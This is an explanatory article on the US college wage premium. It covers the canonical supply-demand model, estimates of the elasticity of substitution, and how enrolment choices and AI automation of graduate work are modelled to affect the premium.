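# How education choices shape the wage premium for graduates when automation reaches high-skill work

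## What is the skill premium, and why does the supply of graduates matter to it?

The skill premium, or college wage premium, is the wage of workers with a university degree relative to the wage of workers without one. It is an average over very large groups, and economists treat it as a rough price for the abilities that go with a degree. It depends on how many graduates there are for each non-graduate and how strongly employers want them. For most of the past century, new machines raised employers' demand for graduates, but artificial intelligence can now do some of the work that graduates do. The effect on graduate pay depends partly on how many young people continue to take degrees, which in turn depends on the pay.

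### Measuring the premium

Economists usually state the premium as the natural logarithm of the graduate wage minus the logarithm of the non-graduate wage. A difference of 0.01 is one log point. Raising *e* to the power of the difference and subtracting one gives the premium as a percentage. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2010) puts the US premium at 68 log points in 2008, which means the average college graduate earned about 97 percent more than the average high-school graduate (*e*^0.68 − 1 ≈ 0.97). Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) gives 57.5 log points, or 78 percent, for 2026, compared with 62.6 log points, or 87 percent, for 2022.

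A small change in log points is nearly equal to the percentage change, so the drop of 5.1 log points between 2022 and 2026 means that the ratio of graduate to non-graduate wages shrank by about 5 percent. The same change lowered the premium, expressed as a percentage, by 9 points, because that percentage measures the wage gap as a share of the non-graduate's wage.

The size of the premium also depends on which workers are compared. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, compared full-time workers with exactly a college degree to those with exactly a high-school diploma and found a gap of 75 percent in 2023, or 71 percent after adjusting for age and race. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, also included people with postgraduate degrees, who earn more, and found a log wage gap of 0.674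 for 2017, or 96 percent. It is therefore usually more meaningful to track changes within one series than to compare levels across two.

The premium can rise even when graduates are not doing well. Acemoglu and Autor found that much of its rise after 1980 came from falling real wages among less-educated men, while men with just a four-year degree made only modest gains.

### The supply-and-demand model

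Most work on the premium starts from what Acemoglu and Autor call the canonical model. The economy has two kinds of labour, graduate (H) and non-graduate (L), and firms combine them to make output Y:

Y = [(AL·L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AH·H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

AH and AL stand for the productivity of each kind of labour, which technology can change. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. If graduates become 1 percent more expensive relative to non-graduates, firms cut the ratio of graduates to non-graduates by σ percent.

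In a competitive labour market, firms hire each kind of worker until the last hour of work adds just as much to output as it costs in wages. Each wage then equals the extra output from one more hour of that labour. Dividing the graduate wage by the non-graduate wage gives (AH/AL)^((σ−1)/σ) · (H/L)^(−1/σ), and taking logs gives the equation on which the rest of the subject leans:

ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ)·ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ)·ln(H/L)

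The left side is the premium, where wH is the graduate wage and wL is the non-graduate wage. On the right, H/L is the relative supply of graduates. Many workers don't fit neatly into either group because they have some college education but no degree. Autor and colleagues count half of them as graduates and half as non-graduates.

The second term is the effect of graduate supply. When graduates become more plentiful, firms can employ all of them only by putting some on work where a degree adds less, so their relative wage falls. A 1 percent rise in H/L lowers the wage ratio by 1/σ percent.

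In the first term, the effect of graduates' productivity on their relative wage depends on σ. When technology makes graduates more productive, a firm needs fewer of them for a given amount of work, which lowers demand for them. But what they produce also becomes cheaper, so the firm uses more of it, which raises demand. The second effect is larger if σ is greater than 1. At exactly 1 the two cancel, and below 1 an improvement in graduates' productivity lowers their relative wage. Economists call a change that raises the relative demand for graduates skill-biased technical change. Nearly all the literature takes σ to be above 1, so the phrase covers any change that raises AH faster than AL.

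Autor and colleagues write the same relation in a form that brings out the contest between the terms:

ln(wH/wL) = (1/σ)·[D − ln(H/L)]

Here D is relative demand, equal to (σ−1)·ln(AH/AL), in the same units as supply. The premium rises when D grows faster than the log of relative supply and falls when D grows more slowly. This is the "race" between technology and education. Jan Tinbergen proposed the idea in 1974, Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy fitted it to US wages in 1992, and Claudia Goldin and Katz applied it to the whole twentieth century in a 2008 book. It explains how the American premium could rise for decades even as the number of graduates grew.

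For example, if σ is 1.6 and the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 log points with no change in technology, the premium falls by 10/1.6, or 6.25 log points. A premium of 60 log points (82 percent) would fall to 53.75 (71 percent). For the premium to stay the same, D must also rise by 10 log points. Because D is 0.6 times the log of AH/AL, graduates' relative productivity would have to grow by nearly 17 log points. If D rose by 13 log points, the premium would rise by just under 2 log points despite the extra graduates.

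Researchers do not observe D directly. They take data on wages and numbers of workers, choose a value for σ, and attribute the remainder to demand, so their estimate of D includes anything else that moves relative wages. Autor and colleagues accept that weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and changing pay norms may account for some of the growth in demand that they infer after 1979, though they think technology is the main cause.

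### How easily can employers swap graduates for other workers?

σ determines how much each extra graduate lowers the premium, but economists disagree about its value. They usually estimate it by regressing the premium on relative supply over many years, with a time trend as a proxy for growth in demand. Using 59 observations between 1914 and 2017, Autor and colleagues estimated a coefficient on supply of −0.619, which equals −1/σ, so σ is about 1.62. They report that other estimates typically fall between 1 and 2.5.

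Supply and demand both grew for decades, so the regression can separate them only by fluctuations around the trend, and the result depends on the shape the researcher chooses for that trend. Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, point out that a straight-line trend, which worked well for 1963–1987, typically yields a σ of the wrong sign on later data. They instead tied the growth of demand to actual investment in information technology, and they separated the price of skill from the amount of skill each worker has. The separation matters because a graduate's wage is the price per unit of skill times the number of units, so if recent graduates have more skill, relative to high-school leavers, than their predecessors did, the premium rises even if the price stays the same. Their estimate of σ was far above the older estimates of 1.4 to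 1.8.

Bils, Kaymak and Wu (2022), whose *Labor Substitutability among Schooling Groups* gives the newer estimate of 4 to 5, object to the older estimates for a different reason. A regression that removes the long-run trend captures how firms react within a few years. Over a longer period, firms also choose technology to suit the workers who have become plentiful, which makes the groups easier to substitute for one another. Their evidence comes from 60 countries between 1960 and 2010, where schooling expanded enormously and the wage return to a year of schooling did not fall. If σ were 1.5, the best technology available to workers without secondary schooling would have to have deteriorated by 98 percent, which is hard to believe. Avoiding any deterioration requires a σ of at least about 4. The calculation covers all levels of schooling, from primary upward, so it is only indirect evidence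 about university degrees.

The elasticity of substitution between college and high-school graduates, σ, may not be constant. Bengali and colleagues estimated it at about 2.5 for 1961–1996 and about 6.0 for 1997–2023, and concluded that high-school graduates have become closer substitutes for college graduates. The later estimate deserves some caution because it rests on 27 years in which the premium changed fairly little.

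Pooling the published studies has not settled the matter either. The working paper *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, gathered 729 estimates from 76 studies, with a mean of 1.9. It put the US value at 0.6 to 0.9 after correcting for selective publication and for attenuation, the tendency of noisy data to shrink an estimated effect towards zero. The journal version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), treated the same evidence with different statistical methods and corrected in the opposite direction. It found that selective publication dominates and that the implied mean is 4, with a lower bound of 2.

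In the example above, the 10 extra log points of graduates lower the premium by 6.25 log points if σ is 1.6, by 2.5 if it is 4 and by 1.7 if it is 6. A higher σ also makes the premium respond more to relative productivity, because the multiplier (σ−1)/σ rises from 0.375 at 1.6 to 0.75 at 4. Enrolment changes the workforce over decades, so the higher estimates of σ probably deserve more weight here than the traditional 1.5.

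### Two kinds of automation

The canonical model lets technology make workers more productive, but it doesn't let machines take over their tasks. *Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) adds this by treating production as many tasks, each done by graduates, non-graduates or machines. When automation moves a task from people to machines, the effect on the skill premium depends on whether graduates or non-graduates were doing it.

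In low-skill automation, machines take over tasks that workers without degrees do. The standard example is a robot that welds car bodies in place of human welders. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the premium then rises by the share of their tasks that non-graduates lose, divided by σ, with each task weighted by how productive they were at it. If they lose 5 percent and σ is 1.6, the premium rises by about 3 log points.

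In high-skill automation, technology takes over tasks that workers with degrees do. Acemoglu and Restrepo say in a footnote that AI may replace skilled work and so have the opposite effect on the premium. They add that this would not be new, since the machines of the industrial revolution displaced skilled spinners and weavers. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023) models industrial robots as competing with low-skill workers and AI as competing with high-skill ones. In its numerical example, more AI lowers the premium.

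Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, distinguishes AI from earlier computers by how the machine gets its instructions. An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer has written down, so it suits routine work such as bookkeeping, much of which was done by people with a mid-level education. Machine learning infers the steps from examples, so it can do tasks whose rules nobody could have written out, such as writing emails or analysing data.

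The two labels describe tasks, and a single technology can fall under both. AI can also help graduates without replacing them. A tool that lets a lawyer handle twice as many cases raises AH, which raises the premium when σ is above 1. If the tool instead drafts the contracts in the lawyer's place, it lowers the premium.

### From wages back to enrolment

So far the model has taken the number of graduates as given. In reality, it depends on decisions that people make partly with wages in mind. When the premium rises, more young people enrol. A few years later they enter the workforce, and the relative supply of graduates begins to grow, which pushes the premium back down. When the premium falls, fewer people enrol, graduates slowly become scarcer, and the premium partly recovers.

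The supply of graduates responds slowly to changes in the premium, because a degree takes about four years and each new class joins a workforce that contains some forty earlier ones. The premium fell in the United States during the 1970s, and Acemoglu and Autor think this probably discouraged enrolment, though the end of the Vietnam War also contributed because many men had been studying to defer military service. Growth in the supply of young male graduates slowed sharply from 1975, but a similar slowdown among workers with 20 to 29 years of experience appeared only two decades later.

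Many models leave out the effect of the premium on how many people go to university. Acemoglu and Restrepo hold the numbers of graduates and non-graduates constant, and the standard regressions for σ treat supply as determined by demography. This matters little over a year or two, because nearly everyone at work finished studying long before. Over twenty years, it gives the wrong size for the wage effect and can't be used to predict enrolment. Suppose high-skill automation cuts the relative demand for graduates by 10 log points. With σ at 1.6 and a fixed number of graduates, the premium drops by 6.25 log points and stays there. If fewer people go to university, so that relative supply ends up 4 log points lower than it would have been, the lasting drop is 3.75 log points.

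The same feedback weakens the effect of tuition subsidies. A subsidy draws more people into university, the additional graduates lower the premium, and the lower premium discourages others from enrolling. According to Bowlus, Bozkurt and colleagues (2017), in *Wages and Employment*, these wage responses can undo most of the subsidy's direct effect on enrolment. With their higher estimate of σ, wages respond much less and more of the extra enrolment remains.

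## Why did the premium rise for decades while more people took degrees, and why did it stop?

In the United States, the wage premium for college graduates rose for about twenty years and then stopped rising, while graduates became more common the whole time. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, puts the wage gap between college and high-school graduates at 39 percent in 1980 and 79 percent in 2000. In 2023 the gap was slightly smaller than in 2000. Graduates' share of the labour force grew from 31 percent in 2000 to 45 percent at the start of 2025. A long rise in the premium should be hard to sustain if it draws more people into university and the extra graduates push the premium back down.

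### The rise

Autor and colleagues traced the premium back to 1914. It fell until about 1950, with a large drop in the 1940s, when unions were strong, labour was scarce and the government intervened in wages. It recovered in the 1950s and 1960s, slipped in the 1970s, and then climbed past its 1914 level. The relative supply of graduates grew in every period, but growth in supply brings the premium down only when it outpaces growth in demand.

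The table below gives average changes in log points per year. Autor and colleagues infer demand by multiplying the change in the premium by their σ of 1.62 and adding the change in supply. The last column repeats their calculation with a σ of 4, which is closer to the newer estimates.

| Period | Premium | Relative supply | Relative demand if σ = 1.62 | Relative demand if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
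| 1914–1939 | −0.56 | 2.57 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| 1939–1959 | −0.51 | 2.63 | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 1959–1979 | 0.07 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 3.79 |
| 1979–1999 | 1.19 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 7.04 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 2.76 |

On the estimates that set σ at 1.62, the premium rose sharply after 1979 mainly because the supply of graduates grew more slowly. In the 1960s and 1970s, demand for graduates grew by 3.6 log points a year and supply kept pace. After 1979, demand growth rose slightly to 4.2, while supply growth fell from 3.5 to 2.3. Comparing 1939–1979 with 1979–2017, Autor and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the change in the premium's growth to slower supply growth and 38 percent to faster demand growth. Using data to 2023, Katz attributes about three quarters to supply and one quarter to demand.

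The split between supply and demand depends heavily on σ. Between those two long periods, annual growth in relative supply slowed by 0.94 log points, and annual growth in the premium sped up by the same amount. Supply's contribution is the slowdown divided by σ, so its share of the total is 1/σ, which is 62 percent when σ is 1.62 and 25 percent when σ is 4. When σ is 4, growth in demand nearly doubles after 1979, which fits the common view that computers transformed office work in the 1980s and 1990s. Since the higher estimates of σ are better supported over periods this long, the slowdown in supply probably mattered less than Autor and colleagues concluded.

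There is good reason to think technology caused much of the demand shift, whatever its size. Firms and industries moved towards more-educated workers even as those workers became more expensive. If the only change had been that some industries grew and others shrank, employers within each industry would have responded to the higher wages by hiring fewer graduates.

The higher premium also made wages more unequal overall. The wage gain from one extra year of college rose from 7.6 log points in 1980 to 12.6 in 2000. To measure the effect on inequality, Autor and colleagues applied one year's returns to schooling to another year's workers and compared the resulting spread of wages with the actual one. Higher returns account for 75 percent of the increase in the variance of log hourly wages between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 percent of the increase between 2000 and 2017. Katz gets 33 percent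 for 2000–2023. Most of the increase since 2000 has come from growing differences among graduates, so the average premium now predicts an individual graduate's earnings less well.

### The plateau

When the premium stopped rising depends on who counts as a graduate. Bengali and colleagues, who leave out people with postgraduate degrees, find that the premium has moved between about 67 and 80 percent since 2000. In Katz's series, which includes them, the premium rose until 2015 and has been flat since. The difference comes largely from postgraduate study. Between 2000 and 2017, the return to a year of college rose by 1.5 log points and the return to a year of postgraduate study by 4.5.

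Supply doesn't explain the plateau, because growth in relative supply slows slightly after 1999 in the table, which should have helped graduates. Growth in demand falls by nearly half if σ is 1.62, and by more if σ is 4. *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reaches a similar conclusion with σ at 5. It estimates that graduates' productivity relative to non-graduates doubled after 1963 but stopped growing around 2000.

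Generative AI is too recent to be the cause. What did slow demand is less clear, and economists have offered several explanations.

Bengali and colleagues fitted the race model to the years 1961–1996 and projected it forward to 2023, when the predicted premium was about 25 log points above the actual one. The model matches the actual premium if the steady upward push from demand falls from about 2 log points a year to about 0.5, and graduates and high-school leavers become easier to substitute for each other. Easier substitution lowers the premium because graduates earn more partly when they are scarce, and scarcity raises their wages less when employers can hire other workers instead. They class both changes as demand, and estimate that demand began pulling the premium down around 2010.

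This account dates the change well but doesn't identify its source, because the demand trend is a curve fitted to wages. The estimate of substitution is also fragile. When the researchers use one national figure per year instead of separating workers by age and sex, the effect of supply after 1996 is too small to distinguish from zero. Their model also implies that growing supply raised the premium after about 2005, a result they discount.

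Some evidence besides wages supports the same conclusion. McKay reports that in 2010 American employers posted 1.2 online job advertisements requiring a degree for every one that did not, and that by 2020 the ratio was 0.6. Part of that fall may be due to more low-wage employers starting to advertise online.

The minimum wage may explain part of the apparent slowdown in demand for graduates since the 1990s. Katz cites a 2024 paper by Vogel that finds a smaller slowdown once the model includes the minimum wage. Without it, the model attributes the effect of the falling minimum wage in the 1980s to rising demand, which makes the later slowdown look larger than it was.

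Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand offer a more pessimistic explanation in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016). They argue that demand for cognitive work grew strongly until about 2000 and then fell, so many graduates took jobs that people without degrees used to do. If so, the premium can stay roughly flat while the job market gets worse for both groups, because graduates who take these jobs compete with non-graduates and push down their wages too.

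Graduates' real earnings started to decline around 2000 and recovered only after the recession of 2007–2009, which fits the argument for a reversal after 2000. Underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't need a degree, fits it less well. A reversal should have made underemployment rise, but a call for articles from the Russell Sage Foundation, *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates*, puts the rate for recent graduates at around 40 percent over past decades.

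Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer an explanation in which technology never stops favouring graduates. In their model, graduates differ from other workers in that they learn to use new technologies faster. A new technology therefore requires many graduates at first, but fewer as it becomes standardised and everyone learns it. The premium depends on how many of the technologies in use are new.

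If new technologies arrive at a constant rate, however high, the mix of young and old technologies stays the same, and so does the premium. If the rate increases, young technologies make up a larger share of the total and the premium rises. It falls back as those technologies age, even if the rate stays at its new, higher level. For example, graduates used computers more than other workers at first, but their advantage shrank as everyone else caught up.

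The researchers used the text of patents and job advertisements to follow technologies from invention to the workplace. New technologies required more graduates at first and fewer later. Invention sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. When the researchers put that history into the model, the premium rises by 32 percent and then starts to fall in the 2010s.

The match with the actual timing is the best argument for this explanation, because the researchers measured the pace of invention separately from wages. But in *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the pace of invention accounts for only about a quarter of the 105-log-point rise in relative demand for graduates after 1980. The rest is an unexplained residual, as in the older models. That version also forecasts that, if the pace of invention doesn't change again, the premium will have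 returned halfway to its long-run level by 2080.

These explanations can all be partly right, but they have different implications for the next wave of technology. If Hassan and colleagues are correct, a burst of new inventions would raise the premium again for a while, because graduates would be the first to learn them. If employers now find it easy to use high-school graduates instead, the same burst would raise college graduates' wages much less. Neither case takes into account machines that do college graduates' own work.

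### A model in which people choose college

All of these explanations treat the number of graduates as given. *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* (Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which people decide whether to go to college, fitted to US census data from 1940 to 2019. The main results cover men who work full time, and anyone with some college education counts as a college worker.

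Each young person compares the wages they expect over a lifetime with college, Vs, and without it, Vu, both discounted to the present. Each also faces a personal cost of attending, ε, which covers money as well as everything else that makes college hard or unpleasant. They enrol if Vs − Vu is at least as large as ε. The share of a generation that enrols is therefore

Ls = G(Vs − Vu)

where G gives the fraction of people whose cost is below a certain amount. Once at work, people divide their time between producing and training, and training adds to the units of skill that they are later paid for. The two kinds of labour combine as in the canonical model, with an estimated σ of about 2.

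According to the fitted model, the price of a unit of graduate skill relative to a unit of non-graduate skill barely changed in eighty years. The premium rose because the gap in units of skill per worker widened between graduates and non-graduates. Generations that started work after the 1960s arrived with less skill and learned less on the job, and learning declined faster among those without college. By 2000 there were about as many college workers as non-college workers, but the college workers supplied twice as many units of skill.

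The researchers then reran the model, each time holding one element at its 1970 level. In the full model, college workers earned 1.93 times as much as other workers in 2020, up from 1.49 in 1970. If the share of each generation going to college had stayed at its 1970 level, the 2020 ratio would have been 3.03, so the expansion of college cut the premium in the model by about 45 log points. Holding the skill and learning ability of new workers at their 1970 levels gives a 2020 ratio of 1.59, barely above the 1.55 that this version of the model produces for 1970.

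Freezing skill-biased technical change hardly changes the ratio, which is 1.97. This is because non-graduates in the model gain when the graduates they work alongside become more productive. Without that gain, they train less and their own productivity falls behind.

The college expansion result matches the race model's prediction. It is the clearest estimate of how much enrolment restrained the premium, though a higher σ would make that estimate smaller.

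The result for worker quality is harder to interpret. In the model, everyone in a generation with the same schooling starts with the same skill. But the people drawn into college as it expands are probably more able than most who stay out and less able than most who would have gone anyway, so their move lowers average ability in both groups. The model treats the decline in quality as having an outside cause, but rising enrolment may have caused part of it.

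### Why did supply slow down while the premium was rising?

The relative supply of graduates grew more slowly after 1980, which is hard to explain if students respond strongly to wages. Part of the slowdown comes from measuring supply in logarithms, as the race model does. The blog post *Goldin-Katz and the Education Plateau* gives the example of a country where 1 percent of people have degrees and the share rises by half a percentage point every year for fifty years. The logarithm of relative supply rises by 41 log points in the first year and by less than 3 in the last. Steady expansion of college will therefore look like a slowdown in these units until about half of the population has a degree.

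The arithmetic explains only part of the slowdown, because years of schooling also grew more slowly. Average schooling rose by 0.79 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951. It barely changed for those born between 1951 and 1966, and rose by only 0.27 years per decade for the full group born between 1951 and 1993.

Several things held back growth in college attainment. Katz notes that the plateau began with the first generation to reach college age after the Vietnam War draft. He also points to a shift in where college places were added. In the middle of the century, expansion was largely at well-funded public universities. After 1980 it shifted towards community colleges, for-profit colleges and less selective public institutions with less money. Students close to indifferent about enrolling would then have been choosing an education worth less than the average premium suggests.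 More recently, cost has also discouraged enrolment. McKay reports that a four-year degree cost 40 percent more in 2022–2023 than in 2000–2001, while the premium was flat.

The model by Fonseca and colleagues adds the possibility that students respond to the lifetime gain in money from a degree, not to the ratio of wages. Suppose lifetime wages are $2.0 million with a degree and $1.2 million without, and both then fall by $100,000. The premium rises from 67 to 73 percent, but the gain from the degree stays at $800,000.

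In the fitted model, this gain grew strongly through the middle of the century, when wages in general were rising and the ratio was nearly constant, and enrolment grew with it. For people who started work after 1990, the gain stayed high but stopped growing, and enrolment slowed even though the ratio kept rising. However, the model assumes the same spread of college costs for every generation, so it attributes to wages any growth in enrolment that came from new public universities or the draft. It therefore probably overstates how strongly students respond to wages.

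The dates suggest that schooling responded somewhat to the premium. Schooling stagnated among people born between 1951 and 1966, who turned 18 between 1969 and 1984, when the premium mostly fell. It began to rise again among people who turned 18 just after the premium had started rising.

The response can't have been very large, though. The premium rose by about 24 log points between 1979 and 1999. If the supply response η were 1, so that a 1 percent higher premium eventually raised relative supply by 1 percent, the rise should in time have added about 24 log points to relative supply. Much of that should have arrived between 1999 and 2017, as the students of the 1980s and 1990s replaced older workers, but supply grew more slowly in those years than in the previous two decades. Either η is well below 1, or higher costs and poorer colleges cancelled out most of the response. The national figures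 alone can't separate the two.

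## What does automating graduate work do to the premium if the number of graduates is fixed?

Economists isolate automation's effect on labor demand by holding the numbers of graduates and non-graduates constant, ignoring any change in students' choices. This is close to reality for the first few years after a new technology arrives.

High-skill automation lowers the premium. It can do this by reducing graduates' wages, raising non-graduates' wages, or reducing both, with graduates losing more.

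### Tasks and thresholds

The most detailed theory comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*. They describe the economy as a long line of tasks, ranked from the simplest to the most complex. Packing boxes might sit at one end and arguing a court case at the other. Graduates and non-graduates can both do any task, but graduates' advantage grows with complexity. Firms give each task to whoever does it most cheaply, so the line splits up as follows:

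- Machines can do the simplest tasks, from the start of the line up to a point IL.
- Machines can also do some complex tasks, from a point J up to a point IH. These are the tasks that AI opens up.
- People do everything else. Non-graduates do the tasks below a point M, and graduates do those above it.

Low-skill automation moves IL up the line, and high-skill automation moves IH up. Most earlier models of this kind ranked machines and workers on a single scale, so machines could not compete with low-skill and high-skill workers at the same time.

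IL and IH mark what machines can do. Firms use a machine only where it costs less than a person, so a system that can draft contracts has no effect on wages if it costs more than a lawyer.

### Why both wages can fall

Acemoglu and Restrepo split the effect of automation on a group's wage into two parts:

s × (% change in wage) = (% change in the group's share of tasks) + (% change in total output)

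Here s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and each task counts in proportion to the hours that the group spends on it.

The first part is the displacement effect. Graduates who lose some of their tasks crowd into their remaining tasks, and employers will buy more of that work only at a lower price. The second part is the productivity effect. Machines do the automated tasks more cheaply, so the economy produces more, which raises demand for every task and pushes up everyone's wages.

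Unlike the displacement effect, the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. The worst technology for wages is therefore one that is only slightly cheaper than the worker, because it takes away the same tasks as a much cheaper one would but adds almost nothing to output.

Non-graduates can lose too, through what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the ripple effect. Suppose graduates do some mid-level tasks next to the ones that non-graduates do. When AI starts preparing tax returns, some accountants move into office administration and displace people without degrees. The point M moves towards simpler tasks. Some of the wage loss passes from graduates to non-graduates, so the premium falls by less than it would otherwise. The ripple doesn't occur if machines already do all the tasks between the two groups, because the groups then never compete for the same task.

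The table puts illustrative numbers into the model's formulas. AI takes over tasks that fill 5 percent of graduates' working hours, at about a quarter less than graduates cost. Graduates and non-graduates each start with 30 percent of national income, owners of capital get the other 40 percent, and s is 1.6. With a ripple, graduates end up with 3.5 percent fewer tasks and non-graduates with 1.5 percent fewer.

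| | Graduate wage | Non-graduate wage | Premium (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital fixed, no ripple | −2.8% | +0.3% | −3.1 |
| Capital fixed, ripple | −1.9% | −0.6% | −1.25 |
| Capital adjusts, no ripple | −0.7% | +2.4% | −3.1 |
| Capital adjusts, ripple | +0.2% | +1.5% | −1.25 |

In the second row everyone earns less, but the gap narrows. High-skill automation always narrows the gap in the model because graduates, who lose tasks directly, lose more than non-graduates, who are affected indirectly.

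As with low-skill automation, the change in the premium is the share of tasks lost directly, divided by σ. Without a ripple, σ equals s, so the premium changes by 5/1.6, or 3.1 log points. With the ripple in the table, σ is 4, because employers can substitute between the two groups by moving the boundary between their tasks as well as by changing how much of each task they buy. A strong ripple is one reason σ might be as high as the newer estimates suggest. If those estimates are right, automating graduate work should reduce the premium only a little, and non-graduates should share more of the loss.

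Acemoglu and Restrepo say the ripple resembles the move of graduates into less skilled jobs that Beaudry, Green and Sand report for the years after 2000. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper is theoretical and doesn't test the link.

### What changes once firms have built more machines?

In the first two rows of the table, the economy has only the machines it started with. Automation makes firms want more of them, which drives up their price and uses up part of the saving. Over time, the higher return leads investors to build more machines until the return is back to normal. In the example, automation raises output by 0.5 percent at first and by 3.8 percent after this adjustment.

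The extra output raises both groups' wages by the same percentage, so it doesn't change the premium. But total wages now have to be higher than before the automation, so at least one group gains. Non-graduates always gain from high-skill automation in the long run. Graduates may still lose, as in the third row, because they share the productivity gain with non-graduates but bear most or all of the displacement.

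Graduates and non-graduates both gain if they are close enough substitutes, because the ripple effect then spreads the displacement widely. In the published proposition, both gain when they are poor substitutes, but this conflicts with the paper's formula for the wage gap, in which automation changes the gap least when the groups are close substitutes.

The model leaves out new tasks, which might be important over such a long period. If AI creates new work that only graduates can do, their share of tasks could recover without any change in the number of graduates.

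### AI as a tool that graduates work with

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within any task that a machine can do. In practice, a radiologist may use AI to read more scans. The model in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, allows for any degree of substitution between AI and graduates. It combines inputs in stages:

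U = [β1·L^θ + (1−β1)·P^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [β2·H^φ + (1−β2)·G^φ]^(1/φ)

Y = K^α · [β3·U^γ + (1−β3)·S^γ]^((1−α)/γ)

Non-graduates (L) and robots (P) produce low-skill work, U, while graduates (H) and AI (G) produce high-skill work, S. The economy combines U and S with other capital, K, to make output, Y. The β terms are the weights on the inputs. The exponents θ, φ and γ set how easily one input replaces another. Each gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − exponent), so an exponent of 1/2 gives an elasticity of 2.

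If each worker earns what an extra hour of their work adds to output, the ratio of graduate to non-graduate wages is

wH/wL = [β2(1−β3)/(β1·β3)] · H^(φ−1) · L^(1−θ) · U^(θ−γ) · S^(γ−φ)

AI appears only inside S, and more AI raises S. This has two opposite effects on graduates' relative pay. Each graduate has more AI to work with, so an hour of graduate labour adds more high-skill work, in proportion to S^(1−φ). But high-skill work becomes more plentiful, so its price falls relative to low-skill work, in proportion to S^(γ−1). Together, these effects make the premium proportional to S^(γ−φ). More AI therefore lowers the premium if and only if φ is greater than γ, that is, if employers can replace graduates with AI more easily than they can replace high-skill work with low-skill work.

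In the paper's numerical example, the elasticity of substitution between AI and graduates is 2 (φ = 1/2) and that between high-skill and low-skill work is 1.5 (γ = 1/3), so the condition holds. With no AI, graduates earn 2.00 times as much as non-graduates. The ratio falls to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as the stock of robots, to 1.62 when the two are worth the same, and to 1.52 when AI is worth twice as much.

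In a shorter account of the same model, *How will artificial intelligence affect the skill premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2024), AI lowers graduates' wages and raises those of non-graduates, while robots do the opposite. If the stocks of AI and robots grow together, wages change only moderately for either group.

The direction of the result is more useful than its size, because the direction depends only on whether φ is greater than γ, while the size depends heavily on the weights and the units of measurement. The published figures can be reproduced only by counting workers individually and AI in single dollars. With workers in millions, AI in billions of dollars and the same weights, an AI stock equal to the robot stock lowers the wage ratio by less than 1 percent, compared with 19 percent in the simulation.

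The simulated stock of AI is also tiny for the effect it has. It is worth $8.65 billion (half the value of the robot stock), or about $150 per graduate, but the weights imply that it earns 39 percent of all income from high-skill work. If it earned 5 percent, with the same elasticities, the wage ratio would fall by less than 2 percent.

Even the direction of the effect is less certain than it looks, because φ is an assumed value and γ comes from the older literature on σ. As long as there is little AI and few robots, the elasticity of substitution between high-skill and low-skill work is close to σ. If σ is 4, γ is 0.75, and AI would lower the premium only if its elasticity of substitution with graduates were above 4. With an elasticity of 2, AI would raise the premium.

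### Could AI raise the premium?

AI could raise the premium by automating non-graduates' work first. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, AI displaces graduates only if there are enough of them that they do the tasks AI takes over next. If graduates are scarce, non-graduates also do many of the complex tasks, so automating those tasks displaces only non-graduates and always raises the premium. This probably doesn't describe the whole American economy, since almost half of the labour force are counted as graduates. But the same logic applies to any job where most workers don't have degrees, such as answering routine customer calls.

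AI could also widen the gap by complementing graduates. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate how AI and labour combine in the US economy as a whole. Their model combines graduates' labour first with equipment, then with AI, and finally with the labour of non-graduates. People choose their hours but can't change their level of education.

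Fitted to annual data for 1963–2024, the model gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and the combination of graduates and equipment, and about 2.7 between those three combined and non-graduates. By the same test as for the Bloom model, more AI raises the premium because 0.89 is below 2.7.

Luduvice and Pinheiro then changed AI in different ways and compared the economy before and after it had fully adjusted.

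| Change | AI capital | Output | Graduate wage ÷ non-graduate wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.819 |
| AI price halves | +89% | +1.0% | 1.849 |
| Weight of AI in production doubles | +81% | −1.9% | 1.726 |
| Both | +245% | 0.0% | 1.781 |

When AI gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and graduates become more valuable because they work with it. The premium rises by only 1.6 log points. A price fall of this size is realistic, since the quality-adjusted price of AI chips fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024, fast enough to halve in a little over two years.

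Doubling the weight instead lowers the premium by about 5 log points. Luduvice and Pinheiro suggest that the larger weight can represent AI taking on a larger share of tasks, which makes it the closer match to high-skill automation. So even if AI complements graduates, in the sense that a larger stock of it raises their relative pay, the premium can still fall if technology shifts work from graduates to AI.

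The match is imperfect. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms automate only when it saves money, so automation always raises output. Doubling the weight makes production depend on AI whether or not that saves money, and output falls.

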